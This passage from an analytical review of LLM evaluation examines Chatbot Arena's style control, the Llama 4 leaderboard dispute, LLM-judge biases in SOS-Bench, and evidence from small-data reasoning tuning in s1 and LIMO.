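| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
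| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most when Scale corrected for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without formatting, and controlling for formatting alone lifted it from ninth to fifth. That correction makes sense for comparing what the models know. But voters may have marked down unformatted answers because they were harder to read, which is a fair reason.

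People also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests they may have associated the wait with more careful thought. But versions of Claude with extended thinking, which were slower, did better on difficult prompts than versions without it. Correcting for loading time may therefore take away some credit for better answers.

According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has used style control as its default view since May 2025. They describe the same four features in October 2026. Arena's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, doesn't record emoji or tone being added to the text leaderboard. In August 2025, Arena went back to uncorrected scores on its leaderboard of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

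LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients for ordinary chat were fairly stable up to July 2025. LMArena has since published the code behind its rankings, including the part that handles style.

### The chat-optimised Llama 4

A dispute in April 2025 showed the limits of style control. Meta had entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in Arena, which differed from the version it released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers being compared, added the downloadable version to Arena and tightened its rules.

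Controlling for style and tone lowered the experimental model's rank, so at least part of its success came from features that LMArena could measure. Without style control, it ranked ninth on votes from April to July 2025, according to an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. On Scale's leaderboard, what appears to be the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among 13 models. The two leaderboards have different voters and compare different models, so the difference in rank doesn't measure how much the customization helped.

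A regression can remove only the effects of the features it includes. If a model wins votes by being funny or flattering, Arena's four features won't capture that directly, so those votes will raise the model's estimated strength. A style correction also can't reveal that the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people can download.

Private testing gives companies another way to exploit voters' tastes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish their best score and withhold the rest. If all 27 variants had been equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. If the variants differed in style, choosing the highest score would also favor whatever voters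 liked, including qualities that style control doesn't measure.

Companies can also train their models on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena and uses a model as judge, so the gain could reflect better answers to such prompts, a more popular style, or both. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has entered its own models on Arena.

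Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested before release. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, but their scores are preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also weights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores, but this weighting doesn't address a company choosing its most popular variant or training on the votes.

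### When a preference for style is reasonable

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, meaning it looks for patterns in votes without changing the answers. A model that writes out its reasoning on a difficult question produces a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. If voters choose that answer because it is right, the regression may still attribute their choice to its length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the effects of length and correctness by showing voters versions of an answer that differ only in style.

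Voters may also be right to care about style, since good headings help people find what they need in a long answer. Someone choosing an assistant for everyday use might reasonably prefer Arena's uncorrected ranking, because they will get the model's usual style along with its knowledge. The corrected ranking is more useful for testing whether a model's popularity depends on the layout of its answers.

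When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking also measures ability better, and comparisons with other benchmarks gave no sign that it does. The adjustment may have removed some differences in substance as well as style. A more varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, and an answer might use more varied words because it covers more ideas. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together.

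Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict about 98,000 Arena votes. A regression on 11 features of length, formatting and tone ranked a winning case above a losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closely matched models, the figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%. Much of the apparent effect of length therefore seems to come from stronger models writing more.

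Liu nevertheless concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models and calls the top of the leaderboard a "beauty pageant". A 58.5% success rate doesn't support such a strong claim. Also, even when two models are equally good overall, one can give an answer to a particular question that is both better and more organized.

### Ten assistants from one base model

The 21 models in LMSYS's two tables of rank changes are mostly commercial models and large open ones, and none is known to have been tuned on a small dataset. Arena ranked Alpaca and Vicuna in 2023, before it introduced style control, and both used larger training sets than LIMA or AlpaGasus. These rankings therefore can't show whether LIMA or AlpaGasus would still have done well after controlling for voters' preference for length and formatting.

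Huang and colleagues' study comes closer, because it compares different ways of tuning the same base model. In September and October 2026, ten AI agents each had up to six days to turn a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model into an assistant. People then compared these assistants with one another and with Nvidia's own tuned version, without knowing which was which. The study reports human ratings with and without style control alongside benchmark scores, but it doesn't test the effect of using few examples.

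The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Without style control, Nvidia's version had a rating of 1,182 and the best agent-trained model, made by GPT-6 Astra, had 1,161. With style control, their ratings were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days to improve the models. In 65 new comparisons with the Astra-trained model, Nvidia's version won 39 and lost 18. With style control, the two models' ratings were still almost equal, at 1,061 and 1,054.

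The largest improvement came from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the first round, its median answer was 61 tokens, and the model was 207 points behind Nvidia's version with style control. In the second round, its median answer was 508 tokens, and the gap was 35 points. At equal style, that would raise its expected share of votes against Nvidia's version from about 23% to 45%. The short answers may have left out things people wanted to know, or the regression may not fully correct for such a large difference in length.

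In the second round, eight of the ten agents narrowed the style-controlled rating gap between their model and Nvidia's version. The median benchmark gain was only 2% of the distance between the base model and Nvidia's version. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings were not clearly linked to changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). In the first round, the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a maths contest with an answer key, came eighth with human voters. Even with length and formatting controlled, a higher rating was therefore poor evidence that a model had become more accurate.

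## SOS-Bench: judges' scores set against answer keys

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested more directly whether judges' preferences reflect accuracy. They asked judge models to score separate qualities of an answer, made one model's answers worse in several ways, and compared the judges' scores with results on 19 benchmarks that have answer keys.

They were worried that tuning research had come to depend on judges. In their survey of 19 papers, a table marks eight of the ten from 2024 as reporting nothing but preferences, against three of the eight from 2023, including LIMA. (The paper's text gives the 2023 share as 50%.)

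The SOS-Bench paper also compares how four leaderboards scored eight leading models. Scores from LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests graded against answer keys, had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.81 between Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, which both record preferences. Correlations between the two kinds of leaderboard were lower, at 0.40 to 0.68. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 could easily come from a true correlation near zero or near 0.9.

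### Five scores and a verdict

In Arena-Hard, a judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with answers from an early version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions so that, for each pair of answers, it had to say which was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They told the judge not to favor longer answers or let one criterion affect another, but let it decide how much each should count.

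This gave every model an overall score and five separate ones. The table shows how closely each of the five followed the overall score, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers conclude that judges put style ahead of facts and safety. The correlations support this only weakly, because two very poor models produce much of the gap between style and correctness. The next table gives some of the scores from one judge, GPT-4o mini. The early GPT-4 scores 50 on everything because it supplied the reference answers.

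| Model | Overall | Style | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie with preference training | 67.8 | 72.8 | 73.9 | 54.4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.4 | 36.9 | 30.8 | 44.5 | 65.5 |
| Bagel | 8.4 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 8.8 |

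Across all 12 models that GPT-4o mini judged, the overall score has a correlation of 0.995 with style and 0.90 with correctness. Without untuned Llama 3 and OPT-125m, a tiny older model that did even worse, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.98, so correctness tracked the overall score almost as closely as style did among the ten usable assistants. Excluding those two models changes the correlation with conciseness much more, from about zero to −0.65.

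The sizes of the gaps are better evidence for the researchers' view. Magpie here is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned on 450,000 synthetic examples and then on preferences. It led the early GPT-4 by 18 points overall and by 23 on style, but by only 4 on correctness. Evidently, GPT-4o mini rated the two similarly on accuracy, and Magpie's overall lead came mostly from other qualities, which could include useful detail as well as style.

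### A shared impression behind the scores

A judge that favors an answer overall may score it higher on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Feuer and colleagues collected all five scores and the verdict in a single reply, so the style score may just reflect the judge's overall preference.

Their definition of style makes this likely. They defined good style as varied wording and a friendly tone, and told the judge to mark down formulaic features such as needless lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Magpie had the highest style score, although the researchers describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. The sample they print opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues with headings and lists, and closes by wishing the user luck. A judge applying the definition should have marked it down.

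The paper's appendix has more evidence of a halo effect. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden influences that move several scores together, on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so GPT-4o separated accuracy from its general impression to some extent.

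Asking for each score in a separate request would have been a good check. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried this with models that marked student essays, and it halved the halo effect. The study found no credible evidence that the models were more prone to the effect than trained human markers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default to reduce the same effect. Wu and Aji had already found that GPT-4 judged accuracy better when they asked about it alone.

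A correlation of 0.999 between models' average scores is also weak evidence about verdicts on single answers. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in a judge's individual verdicts its own criterion scores can explain. The figure ranges from 74% for GPT-4o mini to 10% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. For a judge like the DeepSeek model, the criterion scores are almost no help in explaining why it preferred an answer.

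### One wrong fact against a change of tone

To avoid relying on judges' own accounts, Feuer and colleagues edited the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. GPT-4o mini also made most of the edits, with instructions not to change any facts. The researchers added the factual errors by hand, changing one important claim in each answer. The table shows how much of its original score the Magpie model lost.

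| Edit | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

From a starting score of 67.8, these losses would leave the model with about 62, 59, 25 and 3.

The edits differ greatly in size. In the printed example, a user wants a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDFs. The original answer recommends formatting the extracted data consistently. The wrong version recommends formatting it inconsistently and leaves the rest of the answer, several hundred words long, unchanged. The sarcastic version adds a jeer to nearly every line, because its prompt included the instruction "Try to annoy the reader." Most people would probably reject the sarcastic answer too, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge it.

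The original answer may itself have been wrong. The user asked for a "dqa chatbot", which in this setting probably means document question answering, but the model took it to mean "Data Quality Assurance". If many of the answers already contained mistakes, one more mistake would make less difference.

Compression also removed content. The original says the system pulls text, tables or images out of a PDF, while the short version says only that it extracts relevant information. Some of the 63% loss may therefore be a fair penalty for missing detail. Earlier editing experiments had the same problem with short answers.

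The small loss for bland wording is evidence against a simple preference for style, since the judge's instructions asked for a varied vocabulary. That edit kept the headings, lists and friendly tone. None of the four edits removed the layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether layout affected GPT-4o mini's judgments.

The results show that a judge can overlook a plain error in a long answer, at least when it isn't asked to check facts. A fairer comparison would replace several central claims or make only one sentence sarcastic.

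In another test, a different Llama 3 model lost almost half its score when references were added to its answers. The references were genuine but not always relevant, and GPT-4o mini often called them unnecessary. It seems to have penalized visible clutter more than a false statement, although the two tests used different models' answers.

### What SOS-Bench measures

SOS-Bench combines existing tests that contain 152,380 questions in total. The researchers group the tests under three headings and treat each heading as a rough measure of a quality an assistant should have: knowledge for honesty, instruction following for helpfulness, and safety for harmlessness.

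The knowledge tests include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The instruction-following tests are IFEval and part of LiveBench. The 12 safety tests include BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes in a model's answers, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Of these groups, safety has 85% of the questions, while instruction following has only 740, so its scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The researchers average accuracy by test size, which appears to mean that larger tests count for more. If so, MMLU-Pro makes up over half of the knowledge score and BBQ almost half of the safety score.

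One safety test, WMDP, has questions on subjects such as biological weapons and gives credit for wrong answers, so a model could get a higher safety score by knowing less.

### Scores and the size of the tuning set

Feuer and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B models tuned on datasets of different sizes, including some they had trained themselves and some that other developers had released. The logarithm of dataset size explained 93% of the variation in knowledge scores, 85% in instruction following and 76% in safety, but only 28% in Arena-Hard scores. Instruction following improved the most as datasets grew.

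The researchers present this as evidence against LIMA's claim that a small set is enough. Adding Mistral 7B models to the chart weakened all four relationships, but the trends remained.

The evidence about small datasets is much thinner than the chart suggests. The paper's appendix lists LIMA among the methods it discusses, but gives no score for a model tuned on LIMA's examples. The smallest dataset for which the paper's tables give both a size and scores is Tülu-Human, with 106,000 examples, more than ten times the upper end of small-data tuning. The published figures therefore can't show how a model tuned on a thousand well-chosen examples would have scored on SOS-Bench.

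Size also varies along with other factors, as another of the paper's comparisons shows. The last three columns are average scores on coding, maths and language tasks.

| Training set | Examples | Coding | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-Human | 106,000 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 35.2 |
| MetaMath | 400,000 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| FLAN | 1,875,000 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
| Replete Coder | 2,830,000 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 35.4 |
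| Llama 3 Instruct | 3,000,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Bagel | 4,000,000 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 39.2 |

Replete Coder has almost as many examples as Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, and most of Replete Coder's are about programming, yet Llama 3 Instruct did far better at coding. The researchers take this as a sign that a broad range of prompts matters as well as the size of the dataset. But Llama 3 Instruct and Bagel also went through preference training, and Meta had far more resources for preparing its data.

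A model can score well against answer keys and still get a low score from a judge. Bagel had the best coding and language scores in this table, but GPT-4o mini gave it 8.4 on Arena-Hard, less than it gave any other tuned model.

Several of the larger datasets date from 2024, when developers could get example answers from better models than in 2023. A trend across such datasets may therefore also partly reflect better example answers.

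The amount of training also rose with dataset size. For the models they tuned themselves, the researchers stopped after two passes through the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first, so a model tuned on a thousand examples would see each one only twice. Zhou and colleagues had trained LIMA for 15 passes. The two-pass limit puts small datasets at a serious disadvantage, since training settings alone can change which of two small datasets looks better.

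Drawing samples of different sizes from one dataset avoids most of these problems, but experiments that did this gave mixed results. Jha and colleagues found that benchmark scores hardly depended on sample size, while Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with it. More data probably helps when the extra examples teach the model something the first thousand didn't. The trend on SOS-Bench is too mixed to show that size itself is the cause.

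### Preference training on Magpie

The judge's scores and the answer keys disagreed most after a second stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Feuer and colleagues compared three tuned models with versions also trained with DPO on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on GPT-4's ratings.

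| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie with DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| Tülu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu with DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat with DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Magpie's judged score on Arena-Hard more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The fall is small but well outside the margin of error of 0.5 points, and Arena-Hard alone would not have shown it.

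Some of the improvement was real, since Magpie gained five points on safety. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error. For UltraChat, the main table shows a slight rise in safety, but the appendix lists a safety score of 46.8 for the DPO version, which would be a fall.

The higher Arena-Hard scores may also reflect longer answers. GPT-4o mini's conciseness score for Magpie fell from 28 to 17 after DPO, and the researchers didn't correct for length. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may also have favored the kind of answer the models had learned to write from GPT-4's ratings.

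Learning from preferences doesn't always reduce knowledge. ORPO, another such method, raised UltraChat's knowledge score slightly, to 23.6, but lowered its safety score to 43.1.

Readers should also not read much into the absolute values of the judged scores. With GPT-4o mini as judge and the five-criterion instructions, the same two versions of Magpie scored 40.8 and 67.8, instead of 18.0 and 40.8. Feuer and colleagues found that rankings on Arena-Hard depended heavily on the judge's instructions and on the model that supplied the reference answers. Judging each pair in both orders made very little difference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* finds that newer judges that mark answers right or wrong are similarly sensitive. Detailed instructions reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy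 rarely changed.

### What the answer keys leave out

An answer key checks facts better than a general preference does, but SOS-Bench covers only part of what people want from an assistant. It scores helpfulness by testing whether a model follows instructions. Feuer and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, a model that understands instructions correctly is at least as helpful as one that doesn't. But all else is rarely equal, and when two models both write a condolence letter of the requested length, one letter can still be much kinder than the other.

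The honesty measure has a similar gap. The researchers acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge, but most of their knowledge tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses confidently could outscore one that says it doesn't know.

Answer-key scores can also depend on form. Every chat model learns a template, a fixed way of marking where the user's message ends and the answer begins. When the researchers tested one Llama 3 model with three different templates, without changing its parameters, its average LiveBench score was 22.8, 19.1 or 12.5. This sensitivity to format might help explain why tuning on MetaMath, a dataset made for teaching maths, produced the lowest maths score of the training sets compared. Some of the benefit of a larger tuning set could also come from learning the format that a marking program requires.

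For some tasks nobody can write an answer key, and even stronger judges still don't agree well with people on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) compared newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with people on conversations among several characters. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.11 to 0.17, little better than chance.

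## A thousand reasoning examples marked by their final answers

Two studies from early 2025 give some evidence, at least for maths, of how tuning on a thousand examples affects accuracy, which the SOS-Bench results don't show. Each study tuned a model on about a thousand problems with worked solutions, then tested it on exam questions that a program marks on the final answer alone.

### Two training sets and one starting model

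Both studies started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters that its developer, Alibaba, had already instruction-tuned.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace (the working before an answer) for each. They chose 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety of subject, treating a long trace as one sign of a difficult question.

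In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied LIMA's idea to reasoning. They searched tens of millions of maths problems, dropped those that a small maths model could solve within four attempts, and kept those that a stronger reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. This left 2,125 problems. DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models wrote solutions, which the researchers scored with a formula that gave length a weight of 30% and based the rest on how often a solution used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". The 800 best-scoring problem-solution pairs became the training set.

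The table shows scores before and after tuning. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, MATH500 has 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and GPQA is one of the science tests in SOS-Bench. Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

| Test | s1: before | s1: after | s1: after, with budget forcing | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 16.5% | 63.3% |
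| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 79.4% | 95.6% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 70.7% |

Even without budget forcing, the s1 model solved 43 more MATH500 problems than its starting model, and LIMO solved 81 more. Those gains are far too large to be luck, and a judge's preference for length or style can't explain them because the problems are marked by their final answers.

LIMO's comparisons with larger training sets are less convincing. The abstract's "45.8% absolute improvement" is LIMO's average lead across ten tests over a model tuned on 100,000 examples from the NuminaMath collection. That model averaged 32.3%, far below the untuned starting model's 49.9%. LIMO's gain over the starting model was smaller but still large, at 28.2 points.

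Ye and colleagues also tuned the same starting model on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 58.3%, against LIMO's 78.1%, and they attribute the gap to unfocused problem selection. But this model scored 39.0% on a test of elementary maths, down from the starting model's 56.7%. That drop may be due more to how the model was trained than to the size of the dataset. Models tuned on other large sets did well. Muennighoff and colleagues list Bespoke-32B, tuned on 17,000 examples, at 63.3% on AIME 2024, the same as LIMO. They list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, tuned on 800,000 examples, at 72.6%.

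### How much one AIME answer moves the score

With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. The s1 model rose from 26.7% to 50.0% by answering 15 questions correctly instead of 8, and budget forcing added two more. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard error of about 9 points.

The two "before" columns are for the same model on the same questions, yet one score is 26.7% and the other 16.5%, a difference of three questions. Changes in the prompt's wording, the software or the settings for generating text can cause such gaps.

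Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how unstable these scores are. They ran nine smaller reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices as it writes. The standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which sets how random those choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8.

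They recommend averaging at least ten runs, but LIMO's revised AIME score is an average of four. More runs reduce the random variation from generating answers, but they don't add questions, so a model that happens to be better at those 30 questions than at similar ones will still look better than it is.

The same researchers re-tested published models under uniform conditions. Reinforcement learning had added little to models already trained to imitate another reasoning model, and many of the reported gains fell within the variation between runs. Tuning on worked solutions, by contrast, gave consistent gains across benchmarks. The models they tested included a 7-billion-parameter one from the s1 project. Small-data tuning for maths therefore has better support than many rival methods of the time, though a lead of two or three AIME questions is very weak evidence that one model is better than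 another.

### The longest thousand against other selection rules

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their chosen 1,000 examples with other selections from the same pool of 59,000. The random, diverse and longest sets each contain 1,000 examples, and the diverse set is sampled evenly across subjects.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
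| Diverse | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| Longest traces | 33.3% | 90.4% | 59.6% |
| All three criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Choosing the longest traces didn't help with maths. Compared with the random thousand, the longest thousand led to one fewer correct answer on both AIME and MATH500. On GPQA, they led to 15 more correct answers out of 198, the best GPQA result in the table. That 7.6-point lead is borderline, since the margins of error the researchers give for similar GPQA comparisons are also about 7.6 points.

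In chat experiments, judges strongly preferred models tuned on the longest thousand answers to models tuned on a random thousand. In these maths experiments, where models were marked on whether their answers were correct, tuning on the longest examples gave no similar advantage. The comparison isn't exact, because a random answer from a chat dataset may be a single sentence, while a random s1 example already includes full working, so choosing the longest examples adds less.

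The full selection rule did better than length alone, but it also used length as a sign of difficulty. The table therefore suggests that length is a poor rule by itself, not that it is useless. Some of the longest traces may come from questions on which Gemini repeated the same reasoning without making progress.

According to *s1*, the random set's true score on AIME could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points lower than the chosen thousand's. The full 59,000 could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than the thousand, so the AIME results can't establish that the rest of the pool was unnecessary. MATH500 is firmer evidence, since the full set and the thousand differ there by at most about 2.6 points. Tuning on the thousand also took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394, although the researchers needed all 59,000 traces before they could choose the thousand.

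Ye and colleagues tested the choice of solution separately from the choice of question. They took 500 questions with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels using their scoring formula, and tuned a model on each level. The higher the level, the better the model did on AIME and MATH500. Because the questions stayed the same and every solution was correct, this is good evidence that the way a solution is written matters. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from length, because the formula combines length with the use of words that suggest checking and exploring.

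Training on short solutions can work too. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang et al. (2025) first used a small set of examples to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at different lengths. They then trained it on its own shortest correct solutions to further problems. The resulting model matched QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model that had supplied the first examples.

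### Working that helps find the answer

Everything a language model has written so far feeds into its next token, so written working acts as scratch paper. One example is an AIME 2024 question that Muennighoff and colleagues print with their model's solution. Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win.

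The model worked through small stacks and listed the sizes at which the player to move loses: 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. It inferred that the losing sizes are the multiples of five and the numbers two above them. There are 404 multiples of five from 5 to 2,020 and 405 numbers two above a multiple of five from 2 to 2,022, so the answer is 809.

A judge reading a chat answer may reward length for a different reason, because a long reply looks thorough. A friendly opening and a closing summary might persuade that judge, but here they would not change the final answer, 809, or its mark.

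Budget forcing tests the effect of extra reasoning more directly, because it changes how long a model reasons without retraining it. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers remove it and add the word "Wait". Doing this twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, and further repeats raised it to 56.7%, where it levelled off. These gains amount to one and two questions, so they are weak evidence on their own. The added word also mattered, as the MATH500 score fell from 93.0% to 90.2% when the researchers made the model continue without one.

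Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to more accurate answers. In another experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues kept generating solutions to each AIME question until one fell under a length limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. They suggest that short solutions tend to come from attempts where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. An analyst who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that reasoning itself reduces accuracy.

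Several separate attempts may also make better use of the same computing time than one long attempt. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on LIMO, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ and found that separate attempts scaled better. They also propose "Shortest Majority Vote", a voting method that takes length into account.

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) provides the best control for the training side. It had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, producing pairs of training answers that differed only in format. The reasoning versions were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took much more compute. With compute held equal, they were the better choice only on open-ended tasks and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, using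 reasoning versions for a quarter to a half of the examples gave most of the benefit.

### What Qwen2.5 already knew

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their model could already reason after pretraining and that tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare this with Zhou and colleagues' explanation of LIMA. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes the s1 result as a sign that reasoning is latent in the pretrained parameters.

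LIMO's results with other starting models fit this view and suggest that a thousand examples do little for a model that lacks the mathematical knowledge. Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 800 examples. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, far below the newer model's 63.3% and 95.6%. Size also mattered. After tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME, while the 72-billion-parameter one scored 68.3%.

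Ye and colleagues credit Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, but its instruction tuning was different too. The examples may also have suited it better, since Qwen2.5 models had filtered the problems and two of the three models that wrote solutions were built on Qwen2.5. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, finds growing support for matching the teacher's solutions to the student, and notes that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *MI-Distillation* (2026) reports that small models have particular trouble learning from long reasoning traces.

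Projects other than s1 and LIMO also depend on this one family of models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a review of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, found that nearly all the projects that tuned on reasoning traces started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Only two sets of models, one of them DeepSeek's own, started from Qwen2.5 base models.

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 20% on AIME 2024. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) ran a similar test on several models. Qwen models often completed MATH-500 questions but never completed more than one of the 30 from AIME 2025. A Llama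 model completed almost none from any test.

Ye and colleagues removed training problems that overlapped with the tests, but no one tuning a finished model can undo its exposure to test problems it may have seen in pretraining. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the starting model had the same pretraining and still failed most AIME questions. *Seirênes* (2026) makes this argument about a smaller Qwen2.5 model, which scored only 10.2% on AIME 2024 before further training. However, long reasoning might help a model recall a solution it has partly memorised.

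AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because the contest took place in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's software page, reports a score of 44.6% for the first version of LIMO, which was tuned on 817 examples and had scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The difference is about four questions and could reflect memorised problems, a harder contest or chance. Still, 44.6% on the new questions is well above the starting model's score on AIME 2024.

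### Starting from base models

Because s1 and LIMO began with instruction-tuned models, they can't show whether a small dataset is enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) started from base models in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They kept training at 51,200 steps and varied the number of distinct examples. They averaged scores across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

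| Examples × passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
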